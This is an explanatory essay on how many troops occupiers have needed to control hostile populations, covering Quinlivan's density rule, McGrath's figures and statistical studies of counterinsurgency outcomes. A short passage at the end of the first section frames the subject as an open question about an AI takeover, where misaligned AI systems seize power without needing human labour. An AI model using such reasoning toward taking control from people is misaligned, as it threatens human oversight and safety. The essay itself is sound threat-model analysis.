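# The manpower needed to control hostile populations, and whether a misaligned AI would need it

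## Why ruling a population takes more people than defeating its army

Controlling a conquered population has often taken more soldiers, officials and time than the conquest itself. Conquest means destroying organised resistance, so that the defending army has surrendered, scattered or died and its government can no longer direct a war. Control means getting the people who live in the territory to obey day after day, by working, paying taxes, following orders and refusing shelter to anyone still fighting. Conquest usually ends on a particular date, but control has to continue for as long as the conqueror stays. In 2003, for example, the American-led invasion of Iraq quickly defeated the Iraqi army and brought down Saddam Hussein. A chaotic stabilisation effort and an insurgency followed, according to *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency*, the Dupuy Institute's short history of how planners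 have counted troops.

In this section, occupation means control of a territory by an outside power that holds it by force. An insurgency is a protracted armed struggle against the ruling authority by non-state fighters who rely on some support from the population, and counterinsurgency is the military, police and political effort to defeat one. "Security forces" means soldiers, paramilitaries and police, both foreign and local. The RAND analyst Quinlivan (1995) also groups them together in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, since all of them keep order. A collaborator is a member of the ruled population who works for the ruler, whether from conviction, for pay or under pressure. The term implies no blame here and includes tax clerks and village policemen as well as paid informers. Compliance is everyday obedience by the ruled, whatever the motive.

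People can easily comply with a ruler without being loyal to it. *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2006) quotes an account of the South Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, where a rice farmer might play the outraged peasant at a communist rally at midnight, then send his children to the government's school and vote the next morning. The local communists reported that 90 percent of the villagers backed the revolution, while the village chief reported that more than 95 percent had voted, nearly all of them for anti-communists. The farmer complied with both sides, but neither could tell what he wanted.

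A ruler can control people who hate it if soldiers are always nearby. In the American Civil War, Union troops garrisoned a number of southern towns whose residents loathed them and were short of food, fuel and housing. Yet the historian Stephen Ash concluded that, of all the people in the occupied South, these residents posed the least threat to the Union army. But keeping soldiers nearby throughout a country takes a very large force. Kalyvas counts an area as under a government's control only if its troops and administrators can move safely there by day and by night, and he calls the forces needed to meet that standard across a whole country in civil war "staggering".

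### Where the labour goes

A regular army wears uniforms, gathers in large units and has commanders who can surrender for everyone under them. Insurgents dress as civilians, live among them and fight in small groups, so the ruler has to work out who the insurgents are before arresting or killing them. Kalyvas calls this the identification problem. He gives the example of an Indian officer in Kashmir who thought very few militants were left. When a journalist asked why the government then kept half a million men there, the officer answered that nobody knew who the militants were.

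Searching for insurgents takes an enormous amount of work. In one month of 1964, government forces in Vietnam carried out 59,996 minor operations and made contact with the communist Vietcong 451 times, or once in about 133 attempts. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in 1966–68 led to any contact. Some of those patrols presumably did good simply by being seen, so the figures overstate the waste, but they still give a sense of how many soldiers can be busy without meeting an enemy.

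Residents often know things about insurgents that patrols do not, and insurgents are badly exposed once somebody names them. Between 1942 and 1944, the French resistance lost more people to betrayal from within its own ranks than to German action. Information from residents is therefore the easiest substitute for searching, but informers may be killed for talking. A Catholic man in County Armagh, long a stronghold of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), said of people who speak out there that "they go down a hole". The Vietcong needed only one or two secret collaborators in a government-held hamlet to make every villager wonder who was listening. A ruler who wants informers must therefore guard the whole village, and keep guarding it after a patrol would normally have left.

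A South Vietnamese official said that his side came and went by day and was too weak to protect people at night. He could not see how thirty people could defend a hamlet when the Vietcong might wait six months before attacking, and could then destroy in one night what the government had spent two years building. Because the attackers choose where and when to strike, the defenders have to guard every hamlet all the time.

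The same holds for roads, bridges, power lines, town halls and police stations, and guarding any of them takes more people than it seems to. A week has 168 hours, so if each guard works 56 of them, one sentry position needs three guards, before allowing for illness, leave and training. The total for every place worth attacking soon exceeds what most armies can field. An American journalist reported from Mozambique's civil war that the army would have needed more than a million men just to defend the country's infrastructure, and could field thirty thousand. Such estimates are rough and tend to come from people explaining why a war is going badly, but the gap here is more than thirtyfold. Quinlivan concludes more generally that the forces guarding the population will almost certainly outnumber those hunting guerrillas.

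The conqueror must also run the government. Defeating a state often wrecks the police, courts and ministries that kept order, and the conqueror has to take over their work. Suspects need guards, food and some kind of trial. Taxes need assessors and collectors, and collectors who travel between scattered hamlets in small parties are easy targets, so they need escorts. People who dislike their ruler also resist without weapons, by evading taxes, working slowly or running away. Kalyvas regards this as the mildest form of opposition and warns that it can set off more serious kinds if nobody punishes it. Punishing it requires detecting it first, which takes clerks and inspectors as well as soldiers.

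Ruling a population does not always take many people. Quinlivan reports that the United States has about 2.3 sworn police officers per 1,000 inhabitants, or 3.1 including the civilian staff of police departments. The American occupation of Germany after 1945 used a similar proportion once its tasks had shrunk to keeping public order, policing black markets and similar work. Its constabulary had one member for every 450 German civilians, or about 2.2 per 1,000. A ruler needs more people when there is an armed rival that the population can help or fear, even if that rival is small. Kalyvas cites a study of seven insurgencies between 1940 and 1962 in which strong supporters of either side averaged about 7 percent of the population. Most people in a "hostile population" may therefore never take up arms, but ruling them is difficult because a few do and the rest cannot or will not identify those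 few.

### Three ways to measure a force

Planners and historians use three ratios to describe the size of a force. Troop density is the number of security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants of the area where they operate. The tie-down ratio is the number of security personnel per insurgent. The third ratio is the number of security personnel per square kilometre.

A hypothetical province of 400,000 people and 8,000 square kilometres has 500 insurgents. The ruler has 6,000 security personnel there: 2,000 foreign soldiers, 1,000 local paramilitaries and 3,000 local police.

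| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Troop density | 6,000 ÷ 400 thousand inhabitants | 15 per 1,000 inhabitants |
| Tie-down ratio | 6,000 ÷ 500 insurgents | 12 per insurgent |
| Force per area | 6,000 ÷ 8,000 km² | 0.75 per km² |

Suppose the police catch half the insurgents. The tie-down ratio doubles to 24, but the province still has as many villages to guard. If it has 300 villages and each needs a post of ten, half the force is standing guard whether there are 500 insurgents or 250. This is roughly why Quinlivan bases the size of a force on the population. He quotes Richard Clutterbuck, a veteran of the British campaign against communist guerrillas in Malaya, who in 1966 called the idea of needing 10 or 12 soldiers for each guerrilla "a dangerous illusion". American planners later adopted troop density, usually with a rule of thumb of 20 troops per 1,000 residents.

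Density has its own weakness, because it depends on where one draws the boundary. If all the fighting in the invented province happens in one valley of 100,000 people, and the ruler sends 4,000 of the 6,000 there, the density is 40 per 1,000 in the valley but still 15 per 1,000 in the province as a whole.

The tie-down ratio also remains in use. Critics usually object that nobody can count people who are hiding, and analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, abandoned the ratio for that reason. Woodford (2016) argues in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* that this objection is overstated, because if every count of insurgents were wrong by a factor of two, the ratios would shift but the pattern across wars would remain. This is a fair defence if the errors run the same way in every war, but a weaker one if some governments inflate their enemies' numbers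 and others understate them.

The best-known calculation by area comes from T. E. Lawrence, the British officer who worked with the Arab Revolt against Ottoman rule during the First World War. In *The Evolution of a Revolt*, he describes trying to work out, while ill in 1917, how the Turks could hold the country if the Arabs never offered them a battle. He reckoned they would need a fortified post every four square miles, with at least twenty men in each, and arrived at a total of 600,000 soldiers. His arithmetic is loose, since he put the area at perhaps 140,000 square miles, which would require 700,000 men, and a few lines later at 100,000, which would require 500,000. Either way, he was assuming about two men per square kilometre in a region that was largely desert. He also described making war on rebellion as "messy and slow".

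The campaign fits the reasoning, if not the exact figure. When the Arab forces moved north to threaten the railway that supplied Medina, the Turks abandoned their march on Mecca. Half their men dug in around Medina and the other half spread out along the line. Lawrence concluded that the Arabs already held 99 percent of the Hejaz, the region around the two cities, while an undefeated Turkish army held the rest. He was defending his own strategy, and the British fleet had supplied his side with food and water along the coast. Still, the Turkish army in Medina governed very little beyond its trenches.

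The German army in the Soviet Union was in a similar position on a far larger scale. Kalyvas reports that in one area of 43,000 square miles, with more than 1,500 villages and collective farms, it had fewer than 1,700 men for security duties, and only 300 of them took active measures against the partisans. That is one man for every 25 square miles, less than a hundredth of what Lawrence thought the Turks needed. The Germans had driven out the Red Army, but their control was superficial, and their troops and officials appeared only occasionally across much of the occupied territory.

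### What conquerors have wanted from the conquered

When the Germans did turn up in such places, it was generally to round up forced labour, collect food or look around. Those errands say a good deal about why rulers take on the cost of control at all. Conquerors have usually wanted some mixture of four things:

- Labour, in fields, mines, factories and offices, and also as conscripts in the conqueror's own army.
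- Taxes, in money or in kind. Food for the occupying troops belongs here.
- Territory: farmland, ports, minerals, a route to somewhere else, or a buffer against a rival.
- Security, meaning that nobody in the territory attacks the conqueror or helps an enemy to do so.

The list leaves out converts and glory, which some conquerors badly wanted, but it covers most of the goals to which conquerors have been willing to commit resources. These goals differ in how much they require of the ruled population. Labour and taxes require people to act repeatedly and with some care, so a dead or absent population yields neither. Security requires only that people refrain from certain acts, and territory does not in itself require anyone to live there.

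A conqueror that needs the inhabitants only to stay alive and quiet still has to station many troops among them. In 1965 the United States sent troops to the Dominican Republic to head off a civil war. It wanted order and had no use for Dominican labour or taxes. Quinlivan puts the peak American force at 24,000, for a population of about 3.6 million.

These conquerors all drew their soldiers and clerks from limited human populations. Some researchers now worry about conquest by misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. In an AI takeover, such systems would seize effectively all power against human wishes. They might have no use for human workers or taxes, and might not care whether people obeyed them once people could no longer interfere. It is therefore an open question whether a shortage of manpower would limit them as it has limited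 human conquerors.

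## How planners calculate the number of troops required

For most of the twentieth century, the US Army had no formula for how many troops it needed to occupy a territory with a given population. It kept a manual of planning figures from 1941 until the 1990s, but the Army historian McGrath (2006) found in *Boots on the Ground* that these figures mainly concerned logistics.

Commanders relied on experience. In August 1899 General Elwell Otis, who was fighting the Filipino independence movement, told Washington that he needed 50,000 soldiers, and another 15,000 if the rebellion spread to the southern islands. The force peaked at 68,816 in October 1900, close to his combined total of 65,000. His reasoning about the south was less accurate, because the command there never had more than 2,600 men.

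In 1920, T. E. Lawrence published an early calculation of this kind, an estimate of how many posts the Turks would need in Arabia. He called this the "algebraic" part of command, which dealt with fixed quantities such as distance and time. He also used it to plan tactics. If the number of defenders needed depends on the amount of land, attackers who can move quickly need far fewer men. Lawrence reckoned that if the Arabs were five times as mobile as the Turks, they could match them with a fifth of their numbers. His raids were meant to make the Turks put more than the minimum of twenty men into each post.

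But land area has turned out to be a poor guide. Lawrence's posts come to five men per square mile, while the Americans won in the Philippines with a peak of about 0.6. McGrath compared occupations and counterinsurgencies across the twentieth century and found that the size of the territory seemed to have no effect on the number of troops per inhabitant.

### Quinlivan's three bands

Quinlivan based his 1995 calculation of the troops required on the number of inhabitants. In his view, the purpose of a stability operation is to create enough order for most routine civil functions to continue. That involves protecting residents where they live and using population control measures, such as identity checks and curfews, to cut insurgents off from food and help. Both jobs grow with the number of residents. He limited the argument to conflicts in which the insurgents had not yet formed large units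 and begun to fight mobile battles.

He then divided the security forces in past operations by the population and sorted the results into three bands.

| Band (per 1,000) | Case | Security forces | Population | Ratio per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | United States, ordinary policing | sworn officers only | whole country | 2.3 |
| 1 to 4 | US Constabulary, Germany | one per 450 civilians | most of the American zone | 2.2 |
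| 1 to 4 | United Nations, Cambodia | about 20,000 | 9.1 million | 2.2 |
| 4 to 10 | India, Punjab | 115,000 | 20.2 million | 5.7 |
| 4 to 10 | United States, Dominican Republic | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 6.6 |
| Above 10 | Britain, Malaya | 111,000 | 5.5 million | 20 |
| Above 10 | Britain, Northern Ireland | 32,000 | 1.6 million | 20 |

The low ratios come from places where most people were already at peace or where the force had modest aims. The UN mission in Cambodia had no presence outside the large towns and could not plausibly coerce anyone. In Punjab, the Indian government was fighting Sikh militants who had some popular support, and human rights organisations accused it of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions. Quinlivan argued that even such a harsh campaign needed a large force.

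The ratio depends heavily on who is counted. The UN mission also supervised about 60,000 Cambodian police, and adding them would raise the ratio in Cambodia from 2.2 to nearly 9. In Malaya, Quinlivan counted about 40,000 regular soldiers, 29,800 regular police and 41,300 special constables. He left out a Home Guard of 210,000, not all of whom were armed or active at any one time. The regular soldiers alone come to 7 per 1,000, and all the forces including the Home Guard come to 58. The figure of 20 for Malaya is a reasonable choice among several.

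Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive", warned that their results did not always amount to success, and described large forces as "necessary but not sufficient". He also had few cases. Woodford counts 13, but the article's text gives ratios for only the seven in the table, one of which is everyday American policing. The higher count may include cases that appear only in the article's chart. Only Malaya and Northern Ireland in the table reach 20 per 1,000, and Quinlivan did not set that figure as a requirement in 1995.

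Quinlivan concluded that many countries were too big for outsiders to stabilise. Starting with the capital and working outwards does not solve the problem, because capitals have grown too. Before the Second World War, he notes, a small landing party of American marines and sailors could often secure a port. In the early 1990s, Bogotá had about 5 million people, so a ratio of 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents would have required 100,000 for that city alone.

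### How 20 per 1,000 became a rule

Quinlivan went further in a 2003 essay, *Burden of Victory*. According to extracts in Belton's *Three Not-So-Easy Pieces, Cont'd* (2003), he wrote that successful strategies for controlling a population "have required" at least 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. He had added two cases, the NATO missions in Bosnia and Kosovo, which both began with more than 20 per 1,000. He applied the ratio to Iraq, which had almost 25 million people, and got 500,000 troops.

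The ratio of 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants was soon described as older than it was. In October 2003, StrategyPage's *Peacekeeping* (2003) called it a "long time rule of thumb", but added that missions in Africa had often succeeded with five or fewer per 1,000. Peter Krause, in the MIT Center for International Studies' *Troop Levels in Stability Operations* (2007), wrote that earlier writers on counterinsurgency had used either the number of insurgents or a threshold of 10 per 1,000 inhabitants, and credited Quinlivan with the change to 20.

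The US Army and Marine Corps adopted the rule in December 2006 in their counterinsurgency manual, FM 3-24. Paragraph 1-67 rejected the old advice to outnumber insurgents by 10 or 15 to 1 and recommended using troop density instead. It said that most recommendations fell between 20 and 25 troops per 1,000 residents and that 20 was "often considered the minimum", though any figure depended heavily on the situation.

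This passage closely matches one in the introduction to McGrath's book, which the Army had published in the same year. Both works came from the Army's Combined Arms Center at Fort Leavenworth, so the manual may well have borrowed the passage from the book. McGrath's evidence that people recommended 20 to 25 was Quinlivan's two articles and three pieces of journalism and commentary. He quoted the range in order to ask whether history supported it, and he concluded that 20 was too high.

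McGrath also objected to how Quinlivan counted troops. Most sources put the British regular force in Malaya nearer 30,000 than 40,000. Quinlivan included local police and home defence forces in Malaya, but counted only international troops in later versions of his argument. Krause made a similar complaint about the police. He also pointed out that several of Quinlivan's own cases had achieved stability with single-digit ratios, while the French in Algeria had failed with more than 20.

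### McGrath's lower figure

McGrath based his own number on seven operations he considered successful: the Philippines from 1899, Germany, Austria and Japan after 1945, Malaya, Bosnia and Kosovo. He divided the largest force in each by the population. Foreign troops alone averaged 10.76 per 1,000 residents, and only Kosovo, at 21.1, came near 20. Adding the local and hired forces that were fit for duty raised the average to 13.26, which he recommended as a basic planning figure. He thought about 4.1 of the 13.26 should do police work, because the large American city police forces he had examined averaged that ratio.

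McGrath's average is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. He split some operations by period or region to get the ten figures he averaged, and northern Luzon counts twice, once by itself and once as part of the Philippines. The ratios ranged from about 6 in Japan to nearly 25 in Malaya, so the average gives a planner little idea of what one country will need. McGrath also excluded failures and doubtful cases such as Vietnam and Algeria, so his figures show what some successful occupiers used but cannot show that a smaller force would have failed.

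Some of those occupiers may have used more troops than they needed. At the end of the Second World War, the Allies had large armies available and feared resistance that never came. Planners expected to need 56 troops per 1,000 people in Austria, but the actual figure was 11. For Japan they planned 8.3, and 4.9 turned out to be enough. Any such ratio depends on a guess about how many people will resist, and these guesses were far too high.

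### The rule leaves the manuals

American doctrine dropped the number fairly quickly. JP 3-24, a 2009 manual for all the US armed services, kept the idea of troop density but omitted the figure of 20. It warned that commanders might be unable to reach the necessary ratio, and might then have to accept limited objectives or plan for a long campaign. The revised editions of the two manuals, in 2013 and 2014, contained no force ratios at all. The Dupuy Institute thinks the likely reason was a series of statistical studies, most of which gave the rule little support.

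Planners and commentators continued to use the ratio of 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants. Kozelka (2009), in an Army officer's monograph titled *Boots on the Ground*, called it the "standard ratio" and argued from two cases that the chance of success rises as a force approaches it. More recently, *Simple Math Should Discourage Superpower Imperialism* applied a range of 20 to 25 per 1,000 to a country of 30 million people, roughly the population of Venezuela, and calculated that 600,000 to 750,000 troops would be needed. Others still base their estimates on the number of insurgents. The Dupuy Institute's *Comments to Mission* (2026) argued that an American force of tens of thousands could succeed in Iran against a few thousand fighters, but that a resistance of tens of thousands would require a noticeably larger commitment.

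### Rotation, support troops and local forces

A troop density describes the force inside the country on a given day. An army that wants to stay must also have soldiers at home who are resting, retraining or preparing to go. If a fraction *f* of the force is abroad at any time and each tour lasts *T* months, the time between tours is

*T* × (1 − *f*) ÷ *f*.

To give its soldiers two years between six-month tours, an army needs five soldiers in total for every one deployed. With one fifth of the force abroad, each soldier has 6 × 4 = 24 months between tours. With one third abroad, the gap falls to 6 × 2 = 12 months. Four-month tours shorten these gaps to 16 and 8 months. Quinlivan used the five-to-one ratio to calculate that keeping 500,000 troops in Iraq would require a total of 2.5 million, which he called "clearly not feasible".

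Twelve months gives a soldier little time to recover, retrain for conventional war and prepare for the next tour. Training also suffers in units that stay at home. Quinlivan gives the example of an armoured brigade that cannot train as a brigade because its infantry battalion is abroad. He also expected repeated tours to drive experienced soldiers out of the army. He estimated that holding a single city of one million people at just over 10 troops per 1,000 residents could occupy a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions, and that every infantry soldier would have served there within two years.

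The US Congressional Budget Office later made a similar calculation for Iraq, which Hamre quoted in an online discussion. The office found that all American ground combat forces, including the reserves, could sustain an occupation force of only 67,000 to 106,000 people.

Troops who live in the country avoid much of this problem. In Malaya, most British and Commonwealth battalions went home after one to three years, but McGrath notes that the Malay battalions, and the Gurkhas whom Britain recruited in Nepal, stayed for essentially the whole conflict.

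Many of the soldiers in a deployed force never patrol. They cook, repair vehicles, drive supplies, treat the wounded and staff headquarters. Krause reports that the United States had 152,000 troops in Iraq in early 2007, of whom about 60,000, or roughly 40 percent, were combat troops. The support share tends to be larger where there are few usable ports, roads and buildings. Most published ratios include support troops, so a density of 20 troops per 1,000 residents puts far fewer than 20 on the streets for every 1,000 residents.

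Planners count local forces together with foreign ones because a local constable may protect an informer just as well as a foreign soldier can. The constable also speaks the language, knows the neighbourhood and does not leave after a six-month tour. Local police and special constables made up 64 percent of the force that Quinlivan counted in Malaya.

The British insisted at the time that police were no substitute for soldiers in counterinsurgency, and counting the two together hides differences in quality. In Iraq in early 2007, there were 6.3 coalition troops per 1,000 inhabitants. The ratio rises to 11.3 with the Iraqi army included, and to 18.4 with the Iraqi police as well. Krause warned that the highest figure was a best case, since it included every Iraqi unit on the American command's list, whether or not it was ready to fight. McGrath still thought it right to include local forces,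 partly because he expected this to make the ratios from different operations vary far less. But the gap between his highest and lowest cases grew slightly when he included them, from 16.2 to 18.6 per 1,000.

### A worked example

Suppose a foreign power occupies a country of 30 million people, and its planners choose a density of 20 troops per 1,000 residents. They would need 20 × 30,000 = 600,000 troops.

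The country still has a working police force of 4 officers per 1,000 inhabitants, the top of Quinlivan's range for peaceful populations. These 120,000 officers make up 20 percent of the total, which leaves 480,000 people for the foreign power to send. If its soldiers serve six-month tours with 24 months between them, it needs five times that number, or 2.4 million. With only 12 months between tours, it needs three times that number, or 1.44 million.

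If 40 percent of the 480,000 foreign troops in the country are combat troops, as in Iraq, there are 192,000 combat troops. Half of them guard bases, convoys and bridges or wait in reserve. The other 96,000 each patrol for 42 hours a week, a quarter of the time. At any given hour, 24,000 foreign soldiers are on patrol, or one for every 1,250 inhabitants.

The table repeats the sum with McGrath's figure of 13.26 and the same assumptions.

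| Step | At 20 per 1,000 | At 13.26 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total security forces | 600,000 | 398,000 |
| Local police | 120,000 (20%) | 120,000 (30%) |
| Foreign troops in the country | 480,000 | 278,000 |
| Rotation base, 24 months between tours | 2.4 million | 1.39 million |
| Foreign combat troops | 192,000 | 111,000 |
| Foreign soldiers on patrol at a given hour | 24,000 | 13,900 |
| Inhabitants per soldier on patrol | 1,250 | about 2,160 |

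The shares for patrolling and guard duty are invented, and a real planning staff would debate each one. The choice of density would still matter a good deal whatever shares they settled on. Lowering it from 20 to 13.26 per 1,000 residents cuts the total force by a third. The foreign force falls by more, 42 percent, because the number of police stays the same.

The local police are more useful than their share of the total suggests. If they also work 42 hours a week, 30,000 of them are on duty at any hour. That is more than the number of foreign soldiers on patrol, though some of the police will be at desks. They also need no reserve of replacements abroad. If they all deserted, the foreign power would have to send another 120,000 troops to keep the density at 20 per 1,000, and expand its rotation base by 600,000, to 3 million.

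## Whether more troops bring success

Quinlivan's and McGrath's sets of cases were too small to show whether forces of 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants win more often than smaller ones. After 2003, the war in Iraq led the US government to pay for much larger collections of data on past campaigns, which researchers used to compare winners with losers. The researchers reached conflicting answers, in large part because they counted people and defined a win differently.

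### Friedman's 171 campaigns

Jeffrey Friedman, then a doctoral candidate at Harvard, published the broadest of these comparisons in the journal *Security Studies* in 2011. He took an existing list of 173 insurgencies since the First World War and dropped two. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II*, he went through 400 further sources to find the size of each foreign and local force, the number of insurgents, and the land area and population of the places where they fought. He counted a campaign as a success only if the government defeated the insurgents without making political concessions. By that test, governments won 62 of the 171 campaigns, or 36 percent.

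Neither the total number of troops nor the number per square kilometre was related to the outcome. The tie-down ratio mattered only after Friedman added statistical controls to compare campaigns that were alike in other measured respects. Troop density predicted outcomes better than any of these, so Quinlivan seems to have picked the right measure.

The figure of 20 troops per 1,000 was a much worse predictor of success. Friedman tested thresholds between 5 and 50 per 1,000, and none separated winners from losers to a statistically significant degree. Fewer than 40 percent of the forces at or above 20 per 1,000 won, barely more than the 36 percent for all campaigns. In his statistical model, going from 5 troops per 1,000 to 80 raised the predicted chance of success by less than 15 percentage points.

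In South Vietnam, by Friedman's count, the government and its American allies had more than 100 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, five times the minimum that the US Army later put in its manual. But the United States withdrew in 1973, and the state fell two years later.

### Why one study found a much larger effect

Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses reached a more encouraging result for the Pentagon in *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (2010), which used 41 counterinsurgency campaigns since 1945. Four of the 25 forces with more than 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants lost, compared with ten of the 16 below that level.

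They then fitted a curve to the data by logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or do not. If *d* is the number of troops per 1,000 inhabitants, their estimate of the chance of success is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(0.77 − 0.047*d*)).

This formula gives a 50 percent chance of success at about 16 troops per 1,000, 54 percent at 20 and 75 percent at 40. Between 5 and 80 per 1,000, the estimate rises from 37 to 95 percent, a gain of 58 points, whereas Friedman found a gain of fewer than 15. The formula also gives a 32 percent chance of success with zero troops, so it should not be trusted far outside the data.

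Kneece and colleagues acknowledged that this result stopped being statistically significant if they dropped any one of three choices they had made.

One choice was to divide the troops by the population of the area where the fighting took place. Friedman did the same, but most other researchers had used the population of the whole country. The population counts for Malaya and Northern Ireland also left out the Malay and Protestant majorities, on the grounds that the insurgents had almost no influence among them. The table gives some of the resulting changes.

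| Campaign | Troops per 1,000, whole country | Troops per 1,000, area of fighting | Their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 1946–54 | 2.6 | 16.0 | Success |
| Malaya, 1948–60 | 19.2 | 38.5 | Success |
| Kenya, 1952–56 | 10.2 | 47.7 | Success |
| Northern Ireland, 1968–98 | 31.5 | 64.5 | Success |
| Dhofar, in Oman, 1965–76 | 14.7 | 270 | Success |
| Mozambique, 1964–74 | 5.9 | 35.7 | Indecisive |
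| South Vietnam, 1965–73 | 62.7 | 62.7 | Indecisive |

The adjustment makes sense, but it makes the figures harder to use in advance, because a planner has to guess where an insurgency will spread. Drawing the boundaries also takes some judgement, and in Dhofar the choice of boundaries multiplied the density by 18.

Another choice was to count a campaign as a success if the government's side avoided military defeat, so successes included indecisive wars. When Kneece and colleagues counted only outright wins, they found no significant link between troop density and success. In a test that included four other factors, a pattern as strong as the one they saw would have turned up by chance about 25 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent when success meant avoiding defeat.

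The remaining choice was to score as indecisive five wars that many other researchers had scored as defeats. The report's appendix indicates that these were South Vietnam, Algeria, East Timor, and the Portuguese wars in Angola and Mozambique. In all five, the counterinsurgents had more than 30 troops per 1,000 inhabitants in the area of fighting. Counting these wars as defeats raises the number of defeats from four to nine among the 25 wars with more than 20 troops per 1,000.

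There is a case for the lenient scoring. Portugal gave up Angola and Mozambique after its right-wing dictatorship fell in 1974, when its troops still held most of the territory and population. Kneece and colleagues noted that historians still disagree about whether the Americans had largely shut down the insurgency in South Vietnam and forced North Vietnam to invade with a conventional army. Someone studying whether soldiers can suppress an insurgency might reasonably not count these cases as failures of manpower, though they were defeats by the standard of whether the ruler kept the territory.

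Other researchers have had the same trouble. In December 2009, the institute brought together people from five organisations that had been scoring past insurgencies. At least four of the five had scored each of 36 wars. They agreed completely on only 11, all but one agreed on another 12, and they were more divided on the other 13. They could not agree on how much a government can concede and still count as the winner. With only 41 cases, changing a few scores can create or remove a finding.

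They also disagreed on the number of troops. Kneece and colleagues used a density of 62.7 per 1,000 for South Vietnam, which implies about 1.1 million security personnel in a population of 17.9 million. Friedman's figure of over 100 would imply at least 1.8 million. Part-time militias like Malaya's Home Guard may explain some of the gap.

The claim that 40 per 1,000 is much safer than 20 has a further weakness. Kneece and colleagues wrote that half of the eight forces between 20 and 40 failed, as did three of the 18 at 40 or above. That makes seven defeats above 20, but elsewhere they counted four. The lower total is probably right, because their list of undefeated armies includes eight between 20 and 40. If so, forces in that range lost no more often than larger ones. The fitted curve still rises between 20 and 40 because an upward-sloping curve of this type cannot level off in the middle.

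Both studies found that higher troop density helps when it is measured where the fighting is. Friedman counted only victory without concessions as success, and he found a small effect. Kneece and colleagues found a large effect only when they also counted a stalemate as success. These findings are compatible, since more troops may do a lot to keep a government from losing but little to make the insurgents give up.

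### Counting insurgents instead

Researchers who used the tie-down ratio came to different conclusions, sometimes from the same data. Between 2004 and 2009, the Dupuy Institute collected data on 109 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations for several US government offices, and analysed 83 of them. It found no correlation between troop density and outcome, but governments with more than ten security personnel per insurgent nearly always won, while those with two or fewer usually lost.

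The ratio of security personnel to insurgents mattered most when the insurgents were popular. Against insurgencies with a broad following, governments lost every time they had five or fewer security personnel per insurgent. They won half the time with between six and ten, and three quarters of the time with ten or more. The ratio made little difference against insurgencies with a narrow political or ideological base. A ruler facing a hostile population is closer to the case of a popular insurgency, so these figures are somewhat encouraging for a ruler that can field ten security personnel per insurgent.

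Andrew Hossack and colleagues at the British Ministry of Defence's science laboratory were less optimistic. They analysed 34 conflicts since the First World War and estimated that a ten-to-one advantage gave a 47 percent chance of success, and that even a hundred-to-one advantage gave only a 77 percent chance. Martin Libicki of RAND studied 89 insurgencies and also found that a higher ratio went with fewer insurgent victories, but he described the relationship as "not particularly strong".

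The Center for Army Analysis, a US Army research office, had the Dupuy Institute build a database of 102 conflicts and then produced two studies that disagreed about which ratio to use. In 2009, Justine Blaho and Lisa Kaiser tested 34 possible explanations for the outcomes of 74 of the conflicts. Eleven were significantly related to the outcome, including the number of troops per insurgent in the peak year. They dropped troop density because it had no significant relationship to the outcome.

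In the same year Steven Goode studied 42 conflicts from the database, using troop density instead of counts of insurgents, which he considered unreliable. He concluded that stopping violence from rising and then reversing it took at least 2.8 soldiers per 1,000 residents, and more where the violence was worse. That minimum is about a seventh of what the 20-per-1,000 rule requires. Kneece and colleagues also drew their 41 cases from this database, so studies using the same collection of wars have variously concluded that the minimum is 2.8, that it is 20, and that density does not matter.

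Goode had good reason to distrust the counts of insurgents. Kneece and colleagues reported that the Center for Army Analysis and the British laboratory differed by a factor of two in their estimates of insurgent strength for half the wars they both covered. Nobody had settled whether to count only full-time fighters or to include people such as a teenager paid to bury one bomb or a woman who smuggled supplies. Planners have an even harder job, since the insurgents of a future war do not exist yet. The tie-down ratio may well help explain why past governments won, but it is a poor basis for deciding how many soldiers to send.

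### Harder wars may attract more troops

Governments do not assign troops to wars at random, which is a problem for all these comparisons. They may send the most troops to the wars they are most likely to lose.

Suppose a large force always raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. In easy wars, a small force wins 60 percent of the time and a large one 80 percent. In hard wars, the figures are 20 and 40 percent. If governments send small forces to the easy wars and large forces to the hard ones, small forces will win 60 percent of the time and large forces 40 percent. More troops would help in both kinds of war, but someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that they lower the chance of winning.

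In *Men, Blood, and Victory*, Kobayashi traced troop levels and deaths through six American occupations, from the Philippines to Iraq. Higher troop levels were associated with more deaths among the occupiers. He attributed this largely to governments sending reinforcements after violence had risen, or to both sides increasing their efforts before important political events.

The bias can also run the other way, since a government that is winning finds it easier to recruit local police, which may raise its troop density. Reinforcements also tend to coincide with other changes. Russia withdrew from Chechnya in 1996, then returned in 1999 and defeated the insurgents militarily. It had a larger force the second time, but it also had a better strategy and recruited many more Chechens, and nobody can tell from the troop totals how much each contributed.

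Large forces might look ineffective only because they went to, for example, bigger or more populous conflicts. Friedman's statistical controls partly address this by comparing conflicts of similar size. Troop density still had a positive but modest relationship with success across his tests. But he could control only for things that had been measured. Kobayashi lists the insurgents' skill and cohesion, the strength of local grievances and the resolve of the occupier among the influences on an occupation, and all of these are hard to measure across 171 wars. If generals asked for more men because they could see that an enemy was unusually determined, Friedman's estimate would be too low, and his data could not show by how much.

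Friedman's data also leave out wars that never started, because the list he began with includes only insurgencies that killed at least 1,000 people in battle. An occupier whose large garrison deterred any uprising would not be on it, though deterrence might be the best thing a large garrison can do. Kobayashi looked for this effect and found only a weak relationship between the initial size of a force and the rise of an insurgency. He thought the occupier's political decisions, its opponents' motives and the presence of a peace agreement mattered far more. His six cases cannot settle the matter. The occupation of Japan involved a large army but also followed a formal surrender, so the peace there may not be due to the army alone.

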